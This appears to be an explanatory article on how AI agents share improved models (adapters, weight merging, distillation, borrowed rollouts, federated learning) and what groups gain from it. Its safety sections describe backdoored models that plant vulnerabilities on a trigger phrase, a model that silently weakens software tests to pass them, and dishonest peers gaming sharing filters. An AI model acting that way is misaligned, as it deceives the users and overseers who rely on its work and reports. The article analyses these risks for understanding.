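# Sharing improved AI models among agents: effects on collective capability and safety

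## What agents share when they share a better model

Copying a trained AI model costs far less than training one, so whoever makes a better model can share it with others, who then don't have to repeat the work. Researchers now study what groups of machines, companies or laboratories gain from such sharing. Each copy also carries the original's faults, including any that nobody has noticed.

Suppose a hundred software companies each have a hundred faults in their code and a model that repairs 60 of them. Then one company trains a model that repairs 70. If it keeps the model private, the companies repair 6,010 faults between them. If it publishes the model and everyone else adopts it, they repair 7,000. These figures are made up, but it is true that nearly all of the gain goes to companies that did none of the work, including some competitors. Now suppose that the better model gets one rare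 kind of repair badly wrong. The flaw would damage only one company's software if the model were private, but after everyone adopts the model it damages every company's software, possibly in the same week, and no company can turn to another for a model that still works. This is correlated failure, in which many agents fail at the same time because they share the same flaw.

An agent here is any party that trains, runs or adopts a model. The companies in the example are agents, and so are an AI laboratory, a phone that adjusts its own keyboard model, and a program that uses a language model to work through a task by itself. It matters which kind of agent adopts a model, because a company can spend a month on checks before adopting another party's model, whereas a program may copy a file from another program in seconds with nobody watching.

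A model is a large mathematical function that takes in text or images as numbers and produces an answer. The function contains numbers called weights, often billions of them, which are set during training. Its architecture is the plan for how the weights fit together. A training algorithm gives the model examples, or scores its attempts at a task, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve its next answers. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model.

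Developers usually start with a base model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data or tasks. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) gives cost as a reason for reusing what models have already learned, citing a figure of more than $100 million to develop and train GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Models that descend from the same base model can still end up good at different things, as *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) points out.

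Fine-tuning may change all of a model's weights, or it may leave them unchanged and add a small extra set called an adapter. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, the adapter consists of two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to a table of weights W, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. This makes an adapter easy to send, but the recipient needs the base model to use it.

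### What can pass between agents

The company with the better repair model could send out its training data, the weights, a large pile of the model's answers, or the code and settings with which it trained the model. Soltoggio and colleagues compare such options by how much work the sender must do first and by how much it then has to transmit. With a teacher model's outputs split off from other data, the comparison comes out roughly like this:

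| What passes | Computation before sending | Bandwidth | Privacy | Same architecture needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data or rollouts (recorded attempts at a task) | Little | High, above all for images | Weak: the receiver sees the records | No, but the data must suit the receiver's way of learning |
| Weights, or parts of them | A training run | Often lower than for the data; lowest for small parts | Better: the records stay with the sender | Usually; an adapter needs its own base model |
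| Outputs for distillation | A trained teacher, run once per answer | Depends on the number of answers | Weights stay hidden; the questions may reveal private data | No |
| Code or training recipes | A search for what works | Usually low | The records stay with the sender | Usually not, but the receiver may have to train again |

Soltoggio and colleagues conclude from their own version that the more an agent learns close to its data, the less it has to send. This rule fits the small devices they mostly have in mind, which can send a modest network instead of a great many camera images, but it fits large language models less well. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, while 50,000 short fine-tuning examples might take up a tenth of a gigabyte. For such models, sending an adapter instead of the full set of weights keeps the transfer small. *Good Agentic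 Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice* extends the idea with a 2026 design in which several agents run on one frozen base model and some of them send another a temporary change to its weights, which lasts for a single question.

Agents that share outputs don't need a common architecture. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's answers, and the two can be built differently. The agents in *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (2026) can differ in the same way because they ask their neighbours for predictions and never see the neighbours' weights or raw labels. This also reduces communication. A company that keeps its weights private but sells its model's answers is therefore already giving others something to train on.

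Much of the newest work on language-model agents shares written experience and code instead of changing the weights. *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system for agents that explore an open-ended world, uses a program to merge and rewrite the agents' written lessons into a shared store, but it shares executable skills word for word. This makes sense because a paraphrased program would probably not run. However, any mistake in a skill is copied too, whereas a mistaken lesson is at least reread during merging.

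### Sending to everyone, or waiting for a request

An agent that broadcasts sends what it has learned to all the others, either immediately or on a schedule. This updates every agent quickly, but large groups need many transfers. If each of a hundred agents broadcasts one improvement, that makes 9,900 transfers, many of them useless to the receiver. Under sharing on request, an agent asks for knowledge when it meets a task it cannot do well. This saves bandwidth, but the agents need a way to describe tasks to one another, and an agent can miss knowledge that it did not know to ask for.

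*Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) describes MOSAIC, a system of the second sort for programs that learn by trial and error. The programs all hold the same frozen network, and each learns a mask, a pattern that switches parts of the network on or off for a given task.

1. The asking agent boils down 128 recorded steps of its task (the situation, the action, the reward) to a list of numbers, and sends this to its peers along with its current score.
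2. Each peer replies with the same kind of list for its own task, its score, and a label for the mask it has learned.
3. The asking agent keeps only those peers whose lists are similar enough to its own (a cosine similarity above 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1) and whose scores are higher than its own.
4. It requests the masks of the peers that remain, and they send them.

Agents send only short messages to everybody, and they send masks only when there is some reason to think the masks will help. But both filters rely on what peers report about themselves. A dishonest peer could pass them by copying the list from the query it received and sending it back with a slightly higher score. Later training adjusts how much the receiver relies on each mask, which should reduce its reliance on a useless one, but not on one that works well and has a flaw that the task never reveals.

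### The collective that Soltoggio and colleagues propose

MOSAIC comes from the same Loughborough University group as the 2024 paper and is a working version of a small part of the system described there. Soltoggio and colleagues imagine many separate units, on robots, satellites, hospital machines or network equipment, that keep learning after deployment and share what they learn. Each unit would combine its own experience with knowledge from others, reuse both on new tasks, and request or send specific pieces of knowledge without a central authority. They call this "shared experience lifelong learning". *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (2023) gives an everyday example of the goal, in which identical agents in different places each learn their own tasks and then share what they learned, so that every user's device can recognise the landmarks of any city.

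The arguments for such a collective are speed and resilience. A unit that works out a defence against a new cyber-attack can share that defence with all the others before the attack reaches them. After one robot has a costly accident, the others can avoid repeating it. If some units break, the rest still hold most of what the group knew, and a mistake by one small unit does less harm than one by a single central model that runs everything.

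All of this depends on the paper's stated assumption that agents do not share models to deceive or undermine one another. That is a reasonable starting point for a hard engineering problem, but it leaves out much of the safety question, which the paper returns to when it discusses risks.

The paper names two risks. The first is that the knowledge an agent receives may be wrong or deliberately misleading, and a fast automatic network would make the consequences worse than they are among people. The paper suggests keeping to a close circle of trusted agents or, better, testing knowledge before use and checking that it fits the receiver's objectives. It adds that when things go wrong in a group with no centre, it may be unclear who is responsible. The second risk is speed, because an agent could pick up an unethical or illegal capability and pass it on before any human steps in. Deleting the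 capability from some agents, or shutting those agents down, might not be enough once others have it, and new knowledge may be difficult to remove after a model has worked it into its weights.

Soltoggio and colleagues reply that the agents would be independent, each with its own objectives, and would form an "efficient, diverse and resilient democracy of AI" as a counterweight to a few large central models. This is a somewhat persuasive answer to the concern about concentrated power. It also gives some reason to expect bad knowledge to spread less widely, at least where agents share on request, because agents with different goals will ask for different things and no single item will necessarily reach them all.

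Differences in agents' goals, which are supposed to keep the collective safe, protect less well against hidden flaws, because agents built on the same base model share its defects whatever their goals. These differences also weaken the assumption that agents will be honest with each other, since the more their goals differ, the more reason some of them have to mislead the others.

### Three kinds of hidden flaw

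The paper's preferred remedy, testing a model before use, addresses flaws that tests can reveal. Hidden flaws are defects that the receiver's ordinary tests do not reveal. They include three distinct kinds, and the repair model from the example could have any of them.

A shared model could have an accidental error. For example, it might mishandle 29 February because that date hardly ever occurred in its training data. Nobody is hiding the error, and a larger and more varied set of tests has a fair chance of finding it.

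A shared model could have a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that someone planted to appear only under a particular condition. For example, the model might write sound code except in projects whose files contain a certain phrase, where it leaves a vulnerability that an intruder could exploit. Running more ordinary tests helps very little, because whoever planted the backdoor chose a phrase that no ordinary test would include.

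The shared model could also have misaligned values, meaning dispositions to pursue ends its developers or users did not intend. Suppose training rewarded the model whenever a piece of software passed its tests. The model may have learned to make tests pass rather than to fix faults, and when it can't fix a fault, it may weaken the test without saying so. A company that judges the model by whether tests pass will rate it highly. This can happen without anyone sabotaging the model, and there is no single phrase to look for. The same disposition might also appear in work unrelated to software tests.

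### Where sharing happens now

Most sharing of weights goes through public repositories. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the main one since 2019. Anyone can post a model there with open weights, which anyone may download and change. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on the site in 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million models and over 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced the chip-maker's agreement to buy the company for about $12.9 billion.

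Many of these models are closely related. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counts 151,448 models on its site derived from Qwen, a family of base models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Even by the lower count, one company's choices about training and data underlie a very large number of other people's models.

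Federated learning is a more tightly organised kind of sharing, in which devices or institutions train a model together but keep their data at home. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the standard round. Each agent trains for a while on its own data, then a central server collects and combines the resulting weights and sends the combined model back to everyone. In some versions there is no server, and neighbouring agents combine their models directly. Soltoggio and colleagues note that companies already use federated learning to comply with privacy rules. In the standard form, participants have little choice about what they adopt, because they all receive the same combined model after every round.

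Sharing is fastest among programs that work on one task together, though they share findings and files and their weights don't change. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of two or four coding agents a common log in which to post facts, failed attempts and pieces of code. Across 720 recorded agent runs, the agents imported one another's files 5,237 times, or about seven times a run. On one of the two sets of tasks, the share of correct answers was 3 to 4 percentage points lower for groups of four than for groups of two. Mao and colleagues attribute this to agents building less of each solution themselves, which makes the parts harder to fit together and lets a defect in one shared piece spoil several submissions. The evidence for the drop is weak, because there were only ten tasks, results varied between repeats by about as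 much as the drop or more, and on the other set one of the two main models did slightly better in groups of four. Agents also shared repairs through the log, and in 80.3 per cent of the runs an agent later imported a revised version of a file it had already taken.

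## How an agent takes in another agent's improvement

A coding agent can run an imported file unchanged, but there are several ways for a company or device to benefit from someone else's better model. It can replace its own model with a copy, merge the two models' weights, train its own model on the other model's answers, or train it on recordings of the other model's attempts at a task.

### Replacing the model with a copy

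The receiver needs the complete weights, the architecture they belong to, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces (tokens) that a language model reads. The receiver loads these files and, without any training, has a model that behaves like the sender's.

Published adapters don't always work with the model they were made for. For *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected adapters that Hugging Face users had published for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Some had the wrong shape for the base model, and others contained extremely large weights or entries that weren't numbers. The 958 adapters left after filtering loaded properly.

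A copied model that loads properly may still perform worse than the model it replaces. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested four base models and 12 published fine-tuned versions of each on 16 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Only 12 of the 48 versions beat their own base model, and the 48 versions averaged 1.11 percentage points below their base models. People had made these versions for particular purposes, at which they may well be better, but a company that adopted one at random for general use would probably have ended up with a worse model.

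An agent that replaces its model with another agent's also loses any abilities that only its old model had. For example, a company whose model repairs 60 faults may adopt one that repairs 70 but can't repair a few of the original 60.

### Merging weights

Merging combines two or more models of the same architecture into a single model, in an attempt to keep the skills of each. The models are normally fine-tuned from one base model, which most methods also use as an input. The merged model is the same size as each original, so it takes no more compute to run. Researchers call the models being merged "experts", since each has usually trained on one kind of task.

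The basic method, task arithmetic, starts by subtracting the base model's weights from each expert's:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Here θ is the full list of a model's weights, and τ, the task vector, records how far fine-tuning moved each of them. The receiver then adds the task vectors to the base, each multiplied by a mixing coefficient λ:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢτᵢ

In a model with only two weights, suppose the base is (1.0, 2.0), expert A is (1.4, 2.0) and expert B is (1.0, 1.5). A's task vector is (+0.4, 0) and B's is (0, −0.5). With λ = 1 for both, the merged model is (1.4, 1.5), which has all of A's change and all of B's. Averaging the two experts is the same calculation with λ = ½ and gives (1.2, 1.75), which has half of each change.

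To see why adding changes to weights can combine skills, suppose each expert took just one training step from the base. That step is −η∇L, where L is the expert's error on its task, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the step size. The sum of the two task vectors is then −η∇(L_A + L_B), which is exactly the step one model would take if it trained on both tasks together. Crisostomi (2026) shows in *Model Merging* that task vectors behave approximately like such steps under standard assumptions. The approximation should get worse as the experts train for longer, because each later step starts from weights that the other expert never had.

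The example worked because A and B changed different weights. Suppose instead that both change a weight that starts at 1.0. A raises it by 0.4 to 1.4, and B lowers it by 0.3 to 0.7. Merging adds both changes and gives 1.1, which is not the value either skill needs, so both suffer. This problem is called interference. In *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that merging vision models does the most harm in the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each piece of the input separately. It does less harm in the attention layers, which combine information across pieces, and almost none in the normalization layers, which only rescale numbers. Their method therefore merges some components, keeps several versions of others, and picks among those versions for each input, which takes some extra storage.

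TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with interference by deciding each disagreement in one direction:

1. It trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top 10%, say) and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the changes that remain and notes whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages the changes that have the same sign as the total and ignores the others.

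Given a change of +0.4 from one expert and −0.3 from B, TIES moves the weight by +0.4. If a third expert had a change of +0.2, TIES would average 0.4 and 0.2 and move the weight by +0.3. Both results discard B's change to that weight. This is a good tradeoff if the change was mostly noise or if B's skill can rely on other weights, and a bad one otherwise.

TIES has had mixed results. In Zhang, Zhang and Feng (2025), *PSO-Merging*, it averaged 58.9 when merging three experts built on Llama-3-8B (for following instructions, writing code and doing mathematics), while task arithmetic averaged 50.5. With eight experts built on FLAN-T5, a much smaller model, TIES scored slightly lower than task arithmetic. In one test in Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Model Merging to Evolution*, a TIES merge of ten experts scored 19.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best single expert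 scored 52.9, and random guessing among the four options would score 25.

Hitit and colleagues tested the messier case in which unrelated developers trained the expert models, with no clear division of labour. Merging all 12 versions of a base model by task arithmetic raised the average score by 1.02 points over the base, and TIES raised it by 0.13. The comparison isn't quite even, because they chose λ = 1 for task arithmetic and λ = 0.1 for TIES after their own trials, and such a small coefficient kept the TIES merge close to the base. The paper also reports that task arithmetic usually beats the best single version, but I would not rely on the table behind that claim, because it lists 75% of the versions of one Qwen model as beating the best of them, which is impossible.

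### Searching for the mixing coefficients

A receiver with some labelled examples from its target task can use them to choose λ instead of guessing. It can try many sets of coefficients, build and score a merged model for each, and keep the best. It can't try every set, since ten experts with ten possible values each already give ten billion combinations.

Akiba and colleagues (2025) use an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of coefficient sets from a bell-shaped distribution, scores the resulting models, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets that did best, and draws again. According to Wang and colleagues, the full method can give each layer its own coefficients and search for new routes through the layers of different models.

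PSO-Merging treats whole models as a swarm of particles. With three experts there are seven of them: the experts, a thinned-out copy of each, and the base. At every step each particle θ gets a velocity v and moves by it:

v ← 0.2v + 2r₁(θ_best − θ) + 2r₂(θ_own − θ)

θ ← θ + v

Here θ_best is the best model any particle has found so far, θ_own is the best this particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. For example, if a particle is at its own best and not yet moving, one of its weights is 1.0, the same weight in the swarm's best model is 1.4, and r₁ is 0.25, then the weight moves to 1.2. The method needs less memory because it runs models without training them. Zhang and colleagues put the requirement at 14 gigabytes for three models of 7 billion weights, compared with 42 gigabytes for a method that learns the coefficients by training.

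Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGM*, replace some of the randomness with learning. Their method sorts past coefficient sets into winners and losers and trains a small network to turn losers into winners. A second network learns the reverse, as a check on the first. After each round, the best merged models become the experts for the next. MERGE³, presented in Crisostomi's thesis, reduces the computation needed to evaluate models by up to 50 times. It uses item response theory, a method from school exam design, to estimate a model's full score from a small set of questions.

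| Experts merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | CMA-ES search | PSO-Merging | EvoGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight FLAN-T5 experts, on their own tasks | 78.9 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| Three Llama-3-8B experts, on their own tasks | 50.5 | 58.9 | 52.0 | 61.1 | not tested |
| Ten Qwen2.5-1.5B experts, on eight new tasks | 34.7 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 34.7 | 35.5 |

The Llama scores come from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Jiang and colleagues. Search clearly helps on the experts' own tasks. But the Llama comparison puts CMA-ES at a disadvantage, because the stated budget allowed it only about 15 evaluations and it needs many. Much of PSO-Merging's lead in that comparison also comes from instruction-following, and in mathematics it scored 51.9, below TIES at 57.5.

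The advantage nearly disappears on new tasks. The Qwen figures in the table are averages over test questions alone. Jiang and colleagues' published averages also include the validation questions that guided the search, which doubles EvoGM's lead over task arithmetic from 0.8 points to 1.6. The best single expert, probably a different one for each task, averages 37.3 on the same test questions, so one merged model for all eight tasks scores lower than picking the right expert. When EvoGM searches separately for each task, it reaches 41.9.

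Every method in the table can only combine the experts it starts from. Wang and colleagues' method, MERGEvolve, also adds random noise to the merged weights and moves in whichever directions raise the score. It comes first on nine of 12 tests. They also say that it produces abilities none of the experts had, because on one science test it correctly answers 13.95% of the questions that every expert got wrong. This is poor evidence of a new ability, because the questions are multiple choice, mostly with four options, and guessing would get about 25% of them right.

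A more basic objection to all this searching is that a receiver with labelled examples could just train on them. Liu and colleagues tested this on 62 tasks, with 100 examples of each. Tuned merges of published adapters beat the base model but did little better than a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. When the merge included that new adapter, it hardly mattered which published adapters joined it, and adapters filled with random numbers did about as well. The published adapters seem to have mildly restrained the model from fitting the few examples too closely, rather than contributing knowledge. Real transfer did appear when Liu and colleagues built a pool of adapters for closely related tasks, a favourable setup that most earlier research on merging had used.

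### Why merging usually needs common ancestry

Averaging the weights of two models can fail even when the models have the same architecture and give the same answers. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input and two internal units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero. In network A, unit 1 has a weight of 2, unit 2 has a weight of −1, and the answer is three times unit 1's result plus unit 2's result. For an input of 1, the answer is 6. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it gives the same answer as A to every input. Averaging the two networks' weights produces a network in which both units multiply by 0.5 and both results count twice, so its answer to an input of 1 is 2 instead of 6.

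Training from scratch does not fix the order of a network's units. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that a network with L internal layers of n units can be written in (n!)^L equivalent ways. A single layer of ten units allows more than 3.6 million. Models fine-tuned from the same base model avoid mismatched orders because they start with their units in the same order and their weights usually don't change much.

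Researchers test for this by measuring the error at points on the straight line between the two models' weights, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, as α goes from 0 to 1. If the error never rises noticeably above that of the worse model, the two have linear mode connectivity, and averaging them is fairly safe. Song and Zheng also give a bound, under which the averaged model's error exceeds the mean of the two models' errors by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L now measures how sharply the error surface can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples this limit. Hitit and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The merging method that lost most, 5.36 points with 12 models, was one of two that moved the weights much further from the base than the rest did.

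Models can be merged without a common ancestor. C²M³, a method in Crisostomi's thesis, lines up the units of separately trained networks before averaging them. But EvoGM works only with experts from one base model, and Zhang and colleagues do not explore merging across different bases.

### Federated averaging as repeated merging

The federated learning round in the previous section is a merge that the participants repeat. In federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, the server weights each participant's model θₖ by nₖ, the number of examples behind it:

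θ_new = Σ (nₖ/n) θₖ = θ_old + Σ (nₖ/n) τₖ

Here n is the total number of examples, θ_old is the model at the start of the round, and τₖ = θₖ − θ_old. This is task arithmetic with λ = nₖ/n. If hospital A has 300 records, hospital B has 100, and their training produces the two experts from the earlier example, the new model is (1.3, 1.875). Both hospitals start the next round from this model, so their models are never more than one round of training away from a common ancestor.

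It also limits interference but doesn't eliminate it. If the hospitals treat very different patients, their task vectors conflict in every round, and the hospital with more records has more influence on the merged model. Training longer between rounds reduces communication but lets the models diverge more before each merge.

### Distilling from outputs

Distillation adjusts the weights of the receiver's own model, the student, to imitate the sender's model, the teacher. It uses a set of questions and the teacher's answers, ideally with the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. The receiver doesn't need the teacher's weights, and the two models can have different architectures.

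The usual measure of how far the student has to go is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each position in a text, with p_T(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and p_S(v) for the student's, it is

KL(p_T‖p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) log [p_T(v)/p_S(v)]

The divergence is calculated by taking the log of the teacher's probability for each token divided by the student's, then averaging these logs in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085 with natural logarithms. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum of the divergences over all positions.

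Often the receiver sees only the teacher's text. It then trains the student to give a high probability to each token v that the teacher wrote, by minimising −log p_S(v). Over many samples, this has the same effect as minimising the divergence, because the average loss equals the divergence plus a constant that the student can't affect. It takes more text, since each position shows only the token the teacher wrote and not its probabilities for every possible token.

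Training on the teacher's text takes little compute, because the student can collect the text once and reuse it. But the student is trained only to continue good text, and in use it has to continue its own. If it has a 1% chance at each token of making a mistake the teacher wouldn't, about 87% of its 200-token answers will contain at least one, and it hasn't been trained to recover from them.

Alternatively, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them token by token, which corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. Developers then often reverse the divergence to KL(p_S‖p_T), which penalizes the student for writing text to which the teacher gives very low probability. But the teacher has to run throughout training, and the sender has to reveal its probabilities for text that somebody else wrote, which a company selling only finished answers doesn't do. Token-by-token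 scoring is also awkward if the two models split text into different tokens.

With either kind of text, the student learns little about situations the questions don't cover, and a much smaller student may be unable to match the teacher. A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on.

### Training on borrowed rollouts

A rollout records what a model saw, what it did at each step, and how the attempt scored. An agent that receives a collection of rollouts can train its own model on them, whatever that model's architecture, as long as it can take the same kinds of action.

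The simplest approach is to keep the successful attempts and train on them as if they were a teacher's text. This amounts to distillation with a filter, and it throws the failures away. Reinforcement learning uses both, making the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. But these methods generally assume that the model learns from its own attempts, and borrowed ones come from a model with different habits. To correct for this, the receiver can weight each action by the ratio

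ρ = p_receiver(action)/p_sender(action)

If the sender's model chose an action with probability 0.5 and the receiver's would choose it with probability 0.1, the action is weighted by the ratio of the two, which is one fifth. The weight of a whole attempt is the product of its actions' ratios. If an attempt has ten actions and each is half as likely under the receiver's model, its weight is 1/1,024 and the receiver learns almost nothing from it. If each is twice as likely, the weight is 1,024, and that one recording can outweigh all the others. Capping the ratios makes training steadier but the correction less exact. The receiver can't calculate the ratios if the sender didn't record its probabilities.

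This correction therefore works best when the two models already behave alike, and worst when the sender's model does something the receiver's would hardly ever try, which may be what is worth learning. Imitating the sender's successful attempts avoids that problem but relies more on the scores. If the sender's scoring rewarded a model for weakening a software test when it couldn't fix the fault, those attempts will count as successes. A receiver with the original software can at least restore the test and rescore those attempts before training on them.

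## How much a group gains from sharing

Training on another agent's rollouts or merging in its weights can improve the receiver, but sending, reading and combining one another's work takes computation that agents could have used for their own tasks. To find out whether sharing benefits the group overall, researchers need a measure of the gain and a baseline to compare it with.

### Two measures and a fair comparison

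The gain from sharing can be measured as a performance gain or a speed-up. The performance gain is how much more n sharing agents score than one agent in the same time. It equals Sₙ(T) − S₁(T), where Sₙ(T) is the score n agents reach by time T. The speed-up is how many times faster the group reaches a fixed score. It equals t₁(s)/tₙ(s), where tₙ(s) is the time n agents need to reach score s. Suppose one agent repairs 60 faults in a day and needs four days to repair 80, while a group of eight repairs 80 in a day. The performance gain after one day is 20 faults, and the speed-up at 80 faults is four.

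Both numbers can be large even if the agents never share anything. If one agent has a 30% chance of proving a theorem in a day, the chance that at least one of eight agents proves it without communicating is 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%, provided somebody can recognise the correct proof. Eight agents may also be faster. If each has the same small chance of finding a solution in every minute of searching, eight working separately will find one in about an eighth of the time, on average.

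A fair test compares the sharing group not only with a single agent but also with the same number of agents that do not share, using equal total computation. Suppose one agent proves a theorem 30% of the time, a group of eight that do not share proves it 94% of the time, and a group of eight that share proves it 96% of the time. Sharing has then added two percentage points, and the other 64 come from having more agents. It also helps to test one agent with eight times the computation, because some problems are easier to solve with one long line of thought than with several short ones.

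The result can also depend on whether researchers count the average agent's score or the best agent's. In the earlier example of a hundred software companies, publishing the better model raised the average number of repaired faults from 60.1 to 70, but the best company repaired 70 either way.

### SKILL: 102 agents with a task each

The largest speed-up comes from SKILL, a 2023 system described in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*. Its 102 agents each learned one of 102 image-recognition tasks, such as telling car models apart or identifying diseases in chest X-rays. All the agents had the same frozen network. Each trained a small set of extra weights for its own task and sent them to the others, so that eventually every agent could do every task. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the researchers worked, this cut the learning time by a factor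 of 101.5, including the time spent communicating and combining what the agents had learned. If the tasks were equally long, a perfect division of the work would have given a factor of 102, so sharing added only about 0.5% to the time.

The comparison is with one agent that learns all the tasks in turn. The group did about as much training as that agent would have, but in parallel. Without sharing, the 102 agents would have finished just as soon, but each would have known only one task.

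This is a real benefit for the average agent. But the tasks were separate, so no agent needed another's results to do its own task well, and none had to choose between competing solutions. The factor of 101.5 is therefore a poor guide to how much sharing helps when all the agents are trying to improve at the same task.

### SAPO: learning from each other's rollouts

Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, tested that case with SAPO, a method in which every agent trains its own model and publishes its rollouts as plain text. Eight copies of a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights practised nine kinds of puzzle whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, including arithmetic, logic and calendar problems.

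In each of 2,000 rounds, an agent trained on eight questions with eight answers to each. Without sharing, it wrote all the answers itself. With sharing, it wrote the answers to some questions and took the rest from other agents. It graded the borrowed answers itself and trained on them as if it had written them, even when it would have been unlikely to.

| Own questions / borrowed questions | Total reward | Increase over no sharing |
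|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 561.79 | – |
| 6 / 2 | 854.43 | 52.1% |
| 4 / 4 | 1,093.31 | 94.6% |
| 2 / 6 | 945.87 | 68.4% |

An even mix was best and nearly doubled the total reward. This total covers all eight agents over the whole of training, so it rises both when agents perform better and when they learn faster. For example, suppose one group scores zero until round 500 of 2,000, another scores zero until round 1,500, and both then score 0.5 in every round. The faster group accumulates three times as much reward even though both end up equally good. In this experiment, the agents that borrowed four or six questions learned faster and also reached higher peaks.

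A bigger problem with the comparison is that only the sharing agents could discard useless questions. The training method compares each answer with the average of the eight answers to the same question, so if all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of being right. All eight will be wrong for about 66% of questions, and an agent working alone will learn from only 2.7 of its eight questions on average. An agent that replaces four of its questions with useful borrowed ones will learn from 5.3. These figures are invented, but they show that filtering could account for much of the gain. Amico and colleagues did not test agents that work alone but write extra answers and filter them. On the other hand, the group whose agents borrowed half their questions did better even though those agents wrote only half as many answers as agents working alone.

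When agents borrowed six of their eight questions, their scores swung up and down during training. Amico and colleagues suggest that strong agents were learning from weaker agents' answers, and that the pool got worse because agents took more from it than they contributed. Each of the eight agents contributed two questions per round and drew six, so the pool received 16 questions and the agents drew 48. Each question therefore went to three agents on average, even before any discards. With the even mix, the agents contributed 32 questions and drew 32.

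Some of what spread through the group was very simple, such as the correct format for answers. Amico and colleagues at first rewarded correct formatting separately, but they dropped that reward because the format spread almost immediately without it.

Amico and colleagues also ran an open demonstration in which thousands of volunteers trained models on their own machines. After about 175 rounds, the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models in the group performed significantly better than the same models trained alone. A stronger model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, did about equally well in the group and alone. No agent filtered borrowed rollouts, so filtering can't explain the weaker model's gain. They think better selection might have helped the stronger model too, but they haven't shown this.

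### Sharing reports and code

Agents can also share written reports explaining what they learned from many attempts at a task. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a server where "laboratories" of language-model agents post research reports and read earlier ones. The agents tried to find better ways of prompting a model to reason, without changing its weights. Agents that could read their own earlier reports raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 11.4% over the baseline. When several laboratories read one another's reports, the increase was 13.7%.

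Both figures are relative to the baseline score. No score can exceed 100%, so the baseline was at most 88%, and sharing between laboratories added at most two percentage points, or about ten problems. Several laboratories also do more work than one, which could explain a difference this small, as could chance. The experiment gives better support for keeping a record of past research than for sharing it.

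Sharing code produced a much larger difference in Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*. The agents there rewrite their own software, meaning the tools and working steps that surround a language model whose weights stay fixed. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks two agents from an archive. It ranks them by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty, which is high for agents that solve different tasks from their nearest neighbours.
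2. Each agent contributes the changes it has made to its own code and a full record of an attempt at a task it had failed.
3. A language model reads both agents' records and writes advice for each agent on what to change.
4. Each agent edits its own code, and the new version joins the archive if it runs and can do basic programming.

Weng and colleagues compared this with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which each agent sees only its own records. Each method produced 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software. The best sharing agent solved 71.0% of the tasks, and the best non-sharing agent solved 56.7%. Even the fifth-best sharing agent solved 58.3%, more than the best non-sharing agent. On Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, the best sharing agent scored 88.3% and the best non-sharing agent scored 68.3%.

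Much of this gain probably came from sharing tools. In the agents' code, Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove the improvements, such as one that checks a proposed repair and one that edits a chosen range of lines. The best sharing agent had eight of them, while the best non-sharing agent had five. Agents in other branches of the archive had invented the four it lacked but had no way to pass them on.

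Weng and colleagues also planted bugs in agents' software. A faulty agent repaired itself in 1.4 rounds on average when paired with an agent that didn't have the bug, compared with five rounds when working alone. The test had only five trials, and the helper's records came from a working version of the software.

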